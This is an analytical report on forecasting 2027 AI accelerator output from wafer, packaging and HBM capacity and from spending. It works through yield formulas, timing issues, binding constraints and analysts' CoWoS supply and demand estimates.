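# Forecasting AI accelerator output from supply-chain capacity and from spending

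## What is being forecast, and the two ways to forecast it

AI accelerators are the chips on which data centres train and run AI models. Nvidia, the largest seller, calls its accelerators GPUs. Google designs its own accelerator, the TPU, and Amazon designs Trainium. The companies seldom publish how many they have sold, and even less often how many they expect to sell, so the figures in circulation for 2027 and later are estimates. Forecasters make these estimates in two ways. A capacity-based forecast starts from the wafers, packaging and memory that factories can supply, and calculates how many accelerators can be made from them. A spending-based forecast starts from what buyers plan to spend or what chip sellers expect to earn, and calculates how many accelerators that money pays for.

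The number matters because it limits the computing available for training and running AI models. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from a policy institute, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that using more chips accounts for about 40% of the growth in the computing used for training, longer training runs for about 33%, and better chips for about 27%. One year's output is also a large share of the world's stock. According to Epoch AI, sales have grown so fast that the last two years of shipments would make up most of that stock even if no chip ever wore out.

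The cap applies to the world and only loosely to any one company. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had less than a quarter of the AI computing capacity running at the end of 2025, so a single developer's capacity can grow faster than world output for a while if the developer takes a larger share.

### From wafer to data centre

The B200, for example, is an accelerator from the Blackwell generation, which Nvidia first shipped in late 2024. Nvidia takes a year or longer to design the chip and pays other companies to make it. In its *2026 Annual Report* (2026), Nvidia names TSMC and Samsung as its wafer makers, SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung as its memory suppliers, and Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet among the firms that assemble and test its products.

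The first large bill for a B200 comes from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. TSMC builds the circuits on a logic wafer, a silicon disc 300 mm across, in hundreds of steps. Based on the price ranges in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its estimates of chip components, a wafer of the kind a B200 needs costs around $18,000. The wafer is then cut into dies, the rectangles of silicon that do the computing. Testing identifies the faulty dies, and the share that works is called the yield. Each wafer gives dozens of usable accelerator dies.

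Those dies need data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it, so a B200 also has 192 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM. Nvidia relies on its suppliers to buy most raw materials but may buy memory directly, according to the *Business* section of its annual report.

TSMC charges separately for packaging. Its CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) process connects two computing dies and eight memory stacks through a thin layer called an interposer. TSMC processes many packages at once on a single wafer, and Epoch AI estimates the price at about $17,000 a wafer for the version Blackwell uses. A failure at this stage is expensive because the dies and memory already attached must also be scrapped. The remaining packages go through final tests at extreme temperatures and voltages.

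*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that the B200 costs roughly $6,000 to produce. Nvidia sells it for $30,000 to $40,000. Some buyers get complete racks from Nvidia, while others buy servers from firms such as Dell and Supermicro, which buy the accelerators from Nvidia. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs and 36 ordinary processors, sells for $40,000 to $50,000 per GPU.

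The end customer is usually a cloud company, which still has to pay for the building, the cooling and the power supply. Hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises accounted for $47.5 billion.

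Custom chips are made in much the same factories but bought differently. Google outlines the design of a TPU, and Broadcom completes the physical design, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google. You et al. estimate that a TPU v7 costs Broadcom around $5,000 to make and Google about $12,000 to buy. Amazon owns its chip designer, Annapurna Labs, and seems to pay about $4,000 for each Trainium2. A dollar of spending therefore buys quite different amounts of hardware for different companies' chips.

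Capacity is also scarcer at some steps than at others. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD together used about 90% of the HBM market and about 87% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity, but only about 10% of its advanced logic wafers. Phones and ordinary processors used much of the rest. A shortage of packaging or memory could therefore stop accelerator production even if logic wafers were plentiful.

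### What counts as output

A forecast that output will "double" is incomplete without a unit. Suppose factories make a million H100s (Nvidia's main accelerator in 2023 and 2024) in one year and 1.2 million B200s in the next. The H100 has one computing die and the B200 has two. Nvidia rates them at 700 and 1,000 watts, respectively. Suppose also that the H100 is priced at $25,000 and the B200 at $35,000, in line with You and colleagues.

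| Unit | Year 1: H100s | Year 2: B200s | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages | 1.0 million | 1.2 million | 20% |
| Computing dies | 1.0 million | 2.4 million | 140% |
| H100-equivalents | 1.0 million | about 2.8 million | about 175% |
| Rated chip power | 0.7 gigawatts | 1.2 gigawatts | about 70% |
| Sales | $25 billion | $42 billion | 68% |

If the factories had made 1.2 million TPU v7s in the second year instead, the computing capacity would have been about the same, and sales would have fallen to around $14 billion.

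This report counts each package as one accelerator. Dies are the most likely source of confusion, because Nvidia has counted both ways. In 2025 it announced an upcoming rack of 72 packages as NVL144, counting the two dies in each package, and in 2026 it went back to calling the rack NVL72. Anyone who took 144 as the number of packages would double the forecast.

H100-equivalents measure computing capacity. The calculation, as Epoch AI defines it, is

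H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

where speed means 8-bit operations per second at the "dense" rating, which leaves out the gains some chips make by skipping zeros. A TPU v7 comes to about 2.3 on this scale. Epoch AI chose 8-bit arithmetic because developers now use it widely for running models and, in the major labs, for training them too.

The choice of number format can greatly change how chips compare. Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell, has the same two-die layout, and SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, puts it at about 3.5 times the GB200's speed in 8-bit work but only 1.6 times in 16-bit work. Nvidia's specifications rate a Rubin GPU at 17.5 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, equivalent to nearly nine H100s. But Rubin's memory bandwidth has risen less than its 8-bit speed, so tasks limited by memory bandwidth will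 gain less than that H100-equivalent figure.

Forecasting chips in watts allows comparison with the capacity of power stations and grid connections, but the count can cover the chips alone or the whole site. Epoch AI adds up each chip's rated maximum power, and warns that a whole data centre draws roughly twice as much, including servers, networking and cooling. In January 2026, its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and the maximum power draw of the chips alone at over 10 gigawatts. Nvidia's plan for a 100-megawatt site has 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or 2.5 kilowatts of site power per GPU.

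The dollar total depends on where in the supply chain one counts it. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip components puts the cost of the parts that the four large designers used in 2025 at about $53 billion. Nvidia alone took in $111 billion of computing revenue in the three quarters to October of that year. Neither figure includes the cost of the data centres.

### The two methods

The capacity-based method comes down to one division:

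accelerators = factory capacity ÷ capacity each accelerator needs

If a packaging plant can process 100,000 wafers a year and gets 15 good packages from each, it can supply 1.5 million accelerators. The forecaster does the same calculation for logic wafers and for memory, then takes the lowest of the three results, because every accelerator needs all three inputs. The input that runs out first is called the binding constraint.

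The spending-based method is also a division:

accelerators = money ÷ price per accelerator

At $25,000 each, $100 billion buys 4 million accelerators. In late 2025, Jensen Huang, a co-founder of Nvidia, gave the same round figures for total revenue and unit sales of the Hopper generation (the H100 and its close relatives) outside China.

Supply-chain capacity sets a ceiling on accelerator output, so a forecaster who treats it as the forecast assumes that buyers will take everything that can be made. Forecasting from spending instead estimates demand, which may exceed what the factories can supply. If it does, prices rise or buyers wait, and dividing the budget by last year's price overestimates the number of chips.

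Some published estimates combine the two methods. Epoch AI estimates the wafers and memory each designer used by converting its estimates of chip sales into components. For Nvidia, AMD and Google, it estimates those sales by dividing revenue by price. Its component figures are derived from its sales figures, so agreement between them is weak evidence for either.

Even for chips already sold, the top of Epoch AI's 90% range is usually about twice the bottom, and Epoch is least sure of its estimates for Amazon. Since the count for 2025 is this uncertain, there is little reason to trust a forecast for 2027 to within 10%.

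### Which year a number belongs to

Factories use up an accelerator's parts weeks before its sale is recorded. For logic, Epoch AI assumes a gap of 10 weeks between the finished wafer and the sale, with a range of 8 to 14. For memory and packaging, it assumes 8 weeks, counted from when a chip enters the packaging line. Accelerators sold in calendar 2027 therefore use packaging capacity from about early November 2026 to early November 2027.

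The logic figure is the less certain of the two, since the FAQ gives 12 weeks and Epoch AI's analysis of supply constraints gives 16. This is partly because a wafer spends a long time in the factory before it is finished, which makes it hard to decide when it counts as used. The uncertainty over logic affected estimates for 2025 less than it might have, because packaging and memory were the scarcer inputs that year.

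Some chips take far longer to sell, or never sell. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s, an improved version of the H100, at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers awaiting export approval. Earlier that year, American export rules had left Nvidia with another 600,000 to 700,000 unsold H20s, a weaker chip it made for China. All of these chips used wafers, memory and packaging, so a count based on capacity includes them and can exceed a count based on sales by more than a million, even when both are correct.

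Installation adds another delay after the sale. Epoch AI estimates that sellers had delivered about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million of them were running, assuming a chip takes one quarter to go from sale to use. A forecast of accelerators made in 2027 is therefore partly a forecast of computing available in 2028.

Companies' fiscal years can also cause dating errors. Nvidia's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday in January and is named for the year in which it ends. The third quarter of its fiscal 2027 ended on October 25, 2026. Fiscal 2028 will run from February 1, 2027 to January 30, 2028, so it nearly matches calendar 2027. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has committed to $203 billion of component and capacity purchases for fiscal 2028. A reader who took that to mean calendar 2028 would place the chips a year late.

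A smaller complication is that Nvidia's fiscal 2027 has 53 weeks, with the extra week in the fourth quarter, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to April. The fourth quarter will therefore be nearly 8% longer than usual, which would raise its sales even if Nvidia sold chips at the same rate. Broadcom's quarters run about two months ahead of the calendar, which affects estimates for the TPU. You and colleagues fit both companies' figures to calendar quarters by assuming a steady rate of sales within each period, which is slightly wrong whenever sales are growing.

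The last distinction is between capacity at the end of a year and production during it. Analysts usually report CoWoS capacity as wafers per month at year-end, and in 2025 that figure rose from 35,000–40,000 to 65,000–75,000. Epoch AI assumes capacity rose in a straight line between the year-end figures and counts wafers from a twelve-month window that starts eight weeks before the calendar year, which gives 580,000 to 625,000 wafers for accelerators sold in 2025. Multiplying the midpoint of the later range by twelve gives 840,000, about 40% too many, because TSMC did not have that capacity in January.

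## How to turn wafers, packaging and memory into a number of accelerators

A capacity-based forecast takes five steps, and most of the judgement goes into the first two.

1. Estimate how much of each input (logic wafers, CoWoS wafers and HBM) factories will supply in the period.
2. Subtract what other products will use.
3. Divide the remainder by the amount that one accelerator needs.
4. Correct for yield, because some dies and some packages fail.
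5. Take the smallest of the three results.

The last step is to find the binding constraint, the input that allows the fewest accelerators. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a think-tank study of export licences for Nvidia's H200, uses the same rule. A power shortage mostly limits how many accelerators buyers can switch on, not how many are made, so a forecaster has less reason to add electricity to the list. Stratechery quotes TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, as saying that cloud companies told him they had started work on power five or six years earlier and that their bottleneck was silicon from TSMC.

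### The three formulas

The dataset on chip components from Epoch AI is a detailed public application of the method. It covers the accelerators of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon for each quarter of 2024 and 2025. Because Epoch AI starts from chips sold, it runs the calculation in the opposite direction from a forecast. Its three formulas are

logic wafers = units ÷ (DPW × die yield × packaging yield)

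CoWoS wafers = units ÷ (PPW × packaging yield)

HBM in dollars = units × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

"Units" means finished accelerators. DPW, or dies per wafer, depends on the die's size and the number of dies in each accelerator. For an accelerator with two computing dies, DPW is the number of pairs that fit on a logic wafer. PPW is the number of packages that fit on a CoWoS wafer. Die yield is typically 50–85% on advanced processes and lower for larger dies. Packaging yield is the share of packages that work after assembly. It appears in all three formulas because the dies and memory in a failed package are lost too.

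A forecaster who starts from capacity turns each formula around. For packaging, units = CoWoS wafers × PPW × packaging yield.

### The inputs for one million B300s

Nvidia's B300, an upgrade of the B200, first shipped in mid-2025. According to SemiAnalysis, Nvidia raised the memory from 192 to 288 gigabytes and revised the compute die, but stayed on TSMC's 4NP process. Figures for the B200's dies should therefore also work for the B300. In its breakdown of the B200's cost, Epoch AI gives two dies of about 800 mm² each, a die yield of 40–70% (most likely 60%), a packaging yield of 65–95%, and a memory price of $14–17 per gigabyte, centred on $15.

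Dies per wafer comes first. Leaving out a 3 mm margin at the edge, a 300 mm wafer has a usable diameter of 294 mm. Dividing its area by 800 mm² gives 85 dies, but rectangles fit badly along a curved edge. A standard approximation subtracts that loss:

dies per wafer ≈ πd²/4A − πd/√(2A)

where d is the usable diameter and A is the area of one die. The result is 85 − 23, or 62 dies. That makes 31 pairs, so DPW is 31.

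The number of packages per wafer depends on the size of the interposer. Epoch AI adds up the areas of everything on it, counting each memory stack as 11 mm by 11 mm, and then estimates the interposer's dimensions. The B300 has two dies and eight stacks, like the B200 taken apart for TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025). The dies and stacks together cover about 2,570 mm², before any gaps between them. 3DTested's *TSMC mulls massive 1,000W-class multi-chiplet processors* puts the largest interposer then available at 2,831 mm². A square that size measures about 53 mm on a side, and 16 of them fit on a wafer in straight rows and columns, compared with almost 24 based on area alone.

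Packaging yield needs a judgement. Blackwell uses CoWoS-L, a version that connects the dies through small silicon bridges instead of one large sheet of silicon. Epoch AI's methodology has its yield improving through 2025 but remaining below the 95–99% of the older CoWoS-S. A figure of 90% fits that description. One million B300s then need:

- **Logic:** 1,000,000 ÷ (31 × 0.60 × 0.90) ≈ 60,000 wafers
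- **Packaging:** 1,000,000 ÷ (16 × 0.90) ≈ 69,000 wafers
- **Memory:** 1,000,000 × 288 × $15 ÷ 0.90 = $4.8 billion, or 320 million gigabytes

The ends of Epoch AI's yield ranges change these numbers considerably.

| Input for one million B300s | Highest yields | Central case | Lowest yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 49,000 | 60,000 | 124,000 |
| CoWoS wafers | 66,000 | 69,000 | 96,000 |
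| HBM, million gigabytes | 303 | 320 | 443 |

The estimate from logic wafers has the widest range because it multiplies two uncertain yields. But when packaging or memory is the binding constraint, an error in die yield doesn't change the forecast.

Component costs provide a rough check on the example. At Epoch AI's prices of $17,500 for a logic wafer and $17,000 for a CoWoS-L wafer, each B300 contains about $1,050 of logic, $1,180 of packaging and $4,800 of memory. Smaller parts add $250 to $800 for the chips in the dataset. Memory then makes up 61–66% of the total, packaging about 15–16% and logic about 13–14%. Epoch AI estimates shares of 63%, 15% and 13% for all four designers' chips in the fourth quarter of 2025. Both calculations use the same prices, so their agreement is not evidence that the prices are right, but it suggests that Epoch AI assumes close to 16 packages per wafer.

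### Estimating supply that companies do not disclose

TSMC does not publish wafer counts for each process, but it does report each process's share of its wafer revenue. Epoch AI divides the revenue from a process by an estimated price per wafer, then by TSMC's share of world capacity, which it puts at about 90%. In the fourth quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3 nm wafers. At $20,000 per wafer, that is about 400,000 wafers from TSMC and 445,000 worldwide. The main source of uncertainty is the price, since Epoch AI's range of $17,000 to $22,000 gives between 364,000 and 471,000 wafers for TSMC alone.

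SemiAnalysis has its own estimates of TSMC's 3 nm shipments, which Epoch AI uses as a check.

| Quarter of 2025 | Epoch AI, 3 nm wafers | SemiAnalysis, 3 nm wafers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 244,000 | 215,000 | 13% |
| Second | 302,000 | 285,000 | 6% |
| Third | 332,000 | 300,000 | 11% |
| Fourth | 400,000 | 385,000 | 4% |

Over the year, Epoch AI's count is about 8% higher than SemiAnalysis's. Epoch AI attributes the gap to its use of one price for every quarter and customer, while the true average varies. Dividing TSMC's 3 nm revenue for 2025 by SemiAnalysis's count gives about $21,600 a wafer, near the top of Epoch AI's range. An 8% gap is small compared with the uncertainty in yields. However, the check covers only 3 nm wafers, and Blackwell's dies are made on 4NP, a process in the 5 nm family.

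Revenue can also lag production. *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) described how TSMC stores nearly finished wafers for customers in a "die bank" and records the revenue only when it completes them. Nvidia was then ordering wafers for H100s well before anyone had the capacity to package them. A revenue-based count places such wafers in a later quarter than the one in which TSMC processed them.

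Packaging has no revenue figure to divide, and TSMC does not disclose its CoWoS capacity, so Epoch AI interpolates linearly between analysts' year-end capacity estimates. The midpoints for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 average 53,750 wafers a month, or 645,000 for calendar 2025. Real capacity grows in jumps as TSMC installs equipment, so the annual total is more reliable than the figure for any one quarter.

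A forecaster who counts only TSMC's packaging lines will miss accelerators that other firms package. SemiAnalysis's *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) notes that packaging firms such as ASE and Amkor can take on CoWoS work, and that Amkor packaged H200s meant for China. Intel has a competing process, EMIB, which Google and Amazon are adopting to different degrees.

HBM makers do not consistently report their HBM revenue. Epoch AI estimates the market from one supplier at a time:

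world HBM market = one supplier's HBM revenue ÷ that supplier's market share

SK Hynix, for instance, has said that HBM made up 40% of its revenue from DRAM (the broader class of memory that includes HBM) in the fourth quarter of 2024. Multiplying its DRAM revenue by 40% gives its HBM revenue, and dividing that by its share of the HBM market, which the research firm Counterpoint provides, gives the size of the market. The result is sensitive to small errors in the share. If a supplier has $2 billion of HBM revenue, the market is $10 billion at a 20% share but $8 billion at a 25% share.

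Epoch AI therefore adjusts the quarterly figures to fit Micron's stated annual totals of about $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025. Goldman Sachs put 2025 at $36 billion. The quarterly figures fall from $7.5 billion at the end of 2024 to $6.5 billion in early 2025, then rise to $11.2 billion by the fourth quarter.

Measuring memory in dollars is convenient for estimating past accelerator output but risky for forecasting, because prices change. If HBM prices rise by 20% and output stays the same, the market still grows by 20%. A forecaster has to convert a dollar forecast into gigabytes at the prices expected for that year, or divide it by the cost of the HBM in each accelerator at those same prices.

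### Finding the binding constraint

Once we know the supply of each input and how much of it each accelerator uses, steps 3 to 5 are quick. Suppose the world's entire 2025 supply of each input had gone into B300s.

| Input | World supply, 2025 | Needed for one million B300s | B300s possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers, 5 nm family | 2.4 million | 60,000 | 40 million |
| CoWoS wafers | 645,000 | 69,000 | 9.3 million |
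| HBM | $35 billion | $4.8 billion | 7.3 million |

Memory runs out first, so the answer is 7.3 million. It is an upper limit, because it skips step 2.

In step 2, a forecaster should subtract only the wafers that other customers are likely to keep. In 2025, about 90% of advanced logic wafers went to something other than the four designers' accelerators. Subtracting 90% of the 5 nm wafers leaves enough for only 4 million B300s and makes logic appear to be the tightest input, but this treats the other customers' share as fixed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) calls logic a softer constraint because accelerator designers could get more wafers by outbidding makers of phone and computer chips, whereas getting more packaging or HBM mostly meant waiting for new capacity.

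How much capacity can shift to accelerators is a judgement about contracts and prices, and it depends on the time horizon. Within a few months, a customer can shift only what it has already reserved. Over a year or two, factories can convert equipment. IFP cites TSMC's statement that its 5 nm and 3 nm processes share 85–90% of their tools. Memory makers can also move production from ordinary DRAM to HBM, but Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit. They add that ordinary DRAM had become so profitable by early 2026 that memory makers had lost much of their reason to switch.

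Supplies counted in the same total may not be interchangeable. The B200 uses memory stacks eight layers high and the B300 uses stacks of twelve, and neither chip can use the other's. The H200 and the B200 use the same type of stack, so IFP can calculate the trade-off between them directly. An H200 has six stacks and a B200 has eight, so if memory is the limit, making 100,000 H200s means making 75,000 fewer B200s.

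Real output is also a mixture of chips. If a forecaster assumes the share of each model in advance, the need per accelerator is a weighted average:

average need = (share of model 1 × need of model 1) + (share of model 2 × need of model 2) + …

The mix of accelerator models can affect the total as much as the supply does. For example, 90% of 2025's HBM is enough for about 6.6 million B300s, assuming a price of $15 a gigabyte and a packaging yield of 90%. If half of the accelerators are H200s, with 141 gigabytes each, the same memory is enough for 8.8 million. A forecast of packages is therefore hard to check if it does not state its mix of models.

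### What accelerators used in 2025

Nvidia accounted for most of what the four designers used of each input in 2025.

| Input | Four designers, 2025 | Nvidia, 2024 | Nvidia, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers | about 10% | 5.4% | 7.4% |
| CoWoS wafers | about 87% | 53.4% | 58.5% |
| HBM, by value | about 90% | 45.6% | 69.3% |

Nvidia's use of HBM almost tripled, from $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion, in a market that roughly doubled.

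Several outside estimates are close to these. Epoch AI reports that the research firm TrendForce put Nvidia's share of HBM at 68%, and that JP Morgan put AMD's use of CoWoS at 52,000 wafers, compared with Epoch AI's 55,000. The largest disagreement is over Google. Epoch AI estimates 81,000 CoWoS wafers for TPUs, while JP Morgan estimates 96,000 for Broadcom, a figure that may include chips Broadcom makes for other customers.

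A shorter analysis from Epoch AI gives higher shares for the same year, at about 12% of logic and over 90% of both CoWoS and HBM. Most of the difference comes from the supply figures. The shorter analysis assumes that logic wafers are finished 16 weeks before the sale, so it compares accelerators with an earlier, smaller supply of 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers, while the quarterly figures in the methodology add up to 3.8 million for calendar 2025. Both 12% of the smaller supply and 10% of the larger come to roughly 400,000 wafers. The methodology is the better source for the shares because it models each quarter separately and treats unsold stock in more detail.

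The annual averages don't show a change in which input was tightest. To see that change, Epoch AI estimates when the inputs were used, assigning two-thirds of the packaging and memory to the quarter before the sale and one-third to the quarter of the sale. If Nvidia sells 300,000 chips between April and June, the packaging for 200,000 of them counts towards January to March.

| Quarter | Four designers' share of CoWoS | Four designers' share of HBM |
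|---|---|---|
| Fourth, 2024 | 98% | about 64% |
| First, 2025 | 99% | about 85% |
| Fourth, 2025 | 84% | 97% |

The packaging shortage eased because TSMC nearly doubled its capacity during 2025. Memory supply tightened, partly because each new chip used more memory. A B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 80 in an H100. American export rules also changed who bought HBM. Chinese companies stockpiled it before restrictions took effect in December 2024, and SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung shipped them about 7 million stacks that month. After the rules closed off most of the Chinese market, Nvidia and the other American designers took a larger share of the supply.

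The quarterly shares are less certain than the annual ones. The 97% for memory depends on how much of Nvidia's year-end stock Epoch AI assigns to the fourth quarter, and the 99% for packaging is so close to the limit that many runs of its model put demand above supply. But other evidence is consistent with the estimates. SK Hynix and Micron had sold out their HBM for the year, and trade reports described unused stock of CoWoS-S in mid-2025. The supply of CoWoS-L, which Blackwell needs, stayed tight, so the 84% for packaging as a whole overstates the spare capacity available to Nvidia.

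The main constraint can change more than once. By March 2026, Chiam and colleagues considered TSMC's 3 nm wafers one of the biggest constraints, if not the biggest, and saw packaging easing further. Nvidia's Rubin, Amazon's Trainium3 and Google's newer TPUs all use 3 nm dies, so they were competing with phone chips for the same factory lines. A forecaster who relied on the 2025 result and checked only packaging and memory could have missed the wafer constraint.

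### Common errors

The most serious mistake is to estimate a year's output as if the year-end capacity had been available all year. For 2025, this overstates CoWoS capacity by 195,000 wafers, or about 2.8 million accelerators using the figures from the B300 example.

Patel and colleagues noted in 2023 that some network chips and FPGAs (chips that customers can reconfigure after manufacture) also go through CoWoS, although AI accounted for the vast majority of demand. If such products took 10% of the 2025 supply, they would displace about 900,000 B300s. The 13% of CoWoS that the four designers did not use is a poor guide to how much to deduct. Epoch AI warns that it includes idle capacity, errors in the estimates, and accelerators from companies it does not track, such as Microsoft and Meta. Subtracting all of it would remove those accelerators from a world total.

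Ordinary processors and network switches matter more on the logic side. Chiam and colleagues expected AI to take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026, counting the processors and network chips that surround the accelerators. TrendForce put AI's share at 36%, up from 5% in 2025. Part of the gap may come from what each firm counts as AI. Dividing all the wafers in the 60% share by the wafers needed per accelerator would overstate the number of accelerators, because some of those wafers go to the surrounding chips.

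Chiam and colleagues also estimate that moving a quarter of the 437,000 smartphone wafers to AI would produce about 700,000 more Rubins, or roughly six per wafer. The B300 example gives nearly 17 accelerators per wafer, so it is a poor basis for estimating Rubin output. Rubin's newer process may have a lower yield, and their estimate may allow for the 3 nm processors and switches in a Rubin system.

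Unsold stock separates what factories make from what companies sell:

sales = production + stock at the start − stock at the end

Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips in such an inventory by multiplying its value by the accelerator share, 70–80% for Nvidia, and dividing by the production cost per chip. Companies value inventory at cost, so dividing by the selling price would give far too few chips. A billion dollars of finished B300s is roughly 130,000 chips at a cost of $7,500 each, but dividing by a price of $40,000 would give only 25,000. For the unsold H20s of 2025, dividing Nvidia's $1.9 billion write-off by the production cost gives 600,000 to 700,000 chips, the same range as independent reports.

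Unfinished chips need more care because each has used only some of its inputs. Epoch AI estimates that about 70% of Nvidia's unfinished chips had reached packaging and so had used CoWoS capacity and memory, while the rest had used only logic wafers. Including unfinished chips also risks counting the same chip twice, as unfinished stock in December and as a sale in March. To avoid this, Epoch AI leaves out unfinished chips for AMD, whose early 2026 sales it could estimate from published results.

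Unsold stock can also grow while capacity is scarce. By early March 2026, according to IFP, Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s for China on top of its unsold stock from 2025. It then paused production while it waited for Chinese approval, and moved the capacity to Rubin.

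## Capacity figures for 2027 and the output they allow

Based on the capacity figures for 2027, output would be about 26 million AI accelerators, with 21 million and 30 million as reasonable low and high cases. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research firm, also forecasts 26 million, up from 15.8 million in 2026. Packaging, logic wafers and memory each allow a similar total, so it is harder to identify which one limits output than it was for 2025.

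DIGITIMES's count of "high-end" cloud accelerators includes Chinese ones. The Taiwanese news site UDN (聯合新聞網) published its September 2026 breakdown as *2027年高階AI加速器突破2500萬顆 ASIC出貨首超GPU*. In that breakdown, Chinese factories make and package 14.1% of the total, or about 3.7 million. Those chips use no TSMC capacity, so the calculation leaves them out until the end. The other 22.3 million have to fit within TSMC's wafer capacity and the world's HBM supply.

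On December 1, DIGITIMES cut its 2027 forecast for Nvidia by 500,000 AI accelerators because of new American export rules, according to 聯合新聞網's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追*. DIGITIMES kept its total forecast at 26 million, which now includes about 8.6 million from Nvidia, just over 8 million from Google and just over 3 million from Amazon.

### Packaging demand

DIGITIMES estimates that customers will want 2.165 million CoWoS wafers from TSMC in 2027. It expects demand for another 466,000 wafers of similar packaging at ASE and Amkor, 5.5 times as many as in 2026, as 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍* reported in November. Morgan Stanley puts demand from the main customers at 2.682 million wafers, up from 1.384 million in 2026. *谁在抢CoWoS？*, from the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), gives that estimate and a total of 2.475 million from UBS.

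DIGITIMES's two figures add up to 2.631 million wafers, 2% below Morgan Stanley's total. The sum is the right figure to compare because Morgan Stanley includes chips that AMD will package mainly at ASE and Amkor. But the two firms may divide their totals differently among customers. Morgan Stanley assigns 664,000 wafers to Broadcom and MediaTek, the two companies that help Google make TPUs, while DIGITIMES assigns them 393,000. DIGITIMES may be counting only their TPU work, in which case the two forecasts could still agree. If its figure covers everything Broadcom and MediaTek make, DIGITIMES assigns about 220,000 more wafers to other customers than Morgan Stanley does, and the close match between the totals is partly luck.

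Morgan Stanley's split by customer shows how much of the demand is not for accelerators at all.

| Customer | 2026, thousand wafers | 2027, thousand wafers | Main products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 780 | 1,222 | Rubin GPUs, Vera CPUs, switch chips |
| AMD | 130 | 530 | Venice CPUs (270 in 2027), MI455 accelerators |
| Broadcom | 300 | 484 | TPUs, switch chips |
| MediaTek | 40 | 180 | TPUs |
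| Amazon's chip suppliers | 88 | 126 | Trainium |
| Marvell and GUC | 31 | 124 | Custom chips for cloud companies |
| Xilinx and Cisco | 15 | 16 | FPGAs, network chips |
| Total | 1,384 | 2,682 | |

Wallstreetcn rounds Nvidia's 2027 demand to 1.2 million, but the increase of 442,000 it reports implies 1.222 million. The rows add up exactly when that figure is used.

Venice and Vera are server CPUs, which run alongside accelerators. Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027* gives the same figure of 270,000 wafers for Venice, enough for 6.75 million CPUs. Vera needs a little over 100,000 wafers. A forecaster who divided all 2.682 million wafers by the number needed per accelerator would therefore count at least 370,000 CPU wafers as accelerator wafers and overestimate accelerator output.

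### Packaging supply

These totals are all demand, which TSMC may not be able to meet. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports market talk of 200,000 wafers a month. Morgan Stanley expects TSMC to go from 130,000 a month in 2026 to 200,000 in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *大摩：2028年AI半導體支出增幅將高於CSP資本支出增幅 看好二台廠*. DIGITIMES expects 220,000 by the end of 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *研調估2027半導體產值破2兆美元 台積電市占衝71.3%*.

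Two other estimates widen the range. In June 2026, a Taiwanese broker expected only 180,000 by the end of 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *TPU、AWS 需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預估*. Industry estimates in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* are lower for 2026, at just over 106,000, and higher for 2027, with a target of 227,000.

The year's supply in the table is calculated from these monthly rates, assuming that capacity rises in a straight line between year-ends. The last column covers the twelve months from early November 2026, to allow for the eight weeks between packaging and sale.

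| Case | End of 2026, per month | End of 2027, per month | Calendar 2027 | For accelerators sold in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 106,000 | 180,000 | 1.72 million | 1.59 million |
| Middle | 130,000 | 200,000 | 1.98 million | 1.85 million |
| High | 140,000 | 220,000 | 2.16 million | 2.01 million |

DIGITIMES puts demand at TSMC at 2.165 million wafers, almost exactly the calendar figure in the high case. TSMC could meet that demand only if its expansion went well from the start of the year.

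Wallstreetcn also cites a forecast that CoWoS supply will fall about 700,000 wafers short of demand in 2027. The same number results from subtracting TSMC's supply of 1.98 million wafers from Morgan Stanley's figure of 2.68 million for demand at all packaging firms. If the forecast rests on that subtraction, the real gap is much smaller, because the other firms' supply is left out. UBS expects the whole industry's capacity to grow from 160,000 wafers a month to 250,000 over 2027. That comes to about 2.46 million wafers for the year, close to UBS's estimate of demand.

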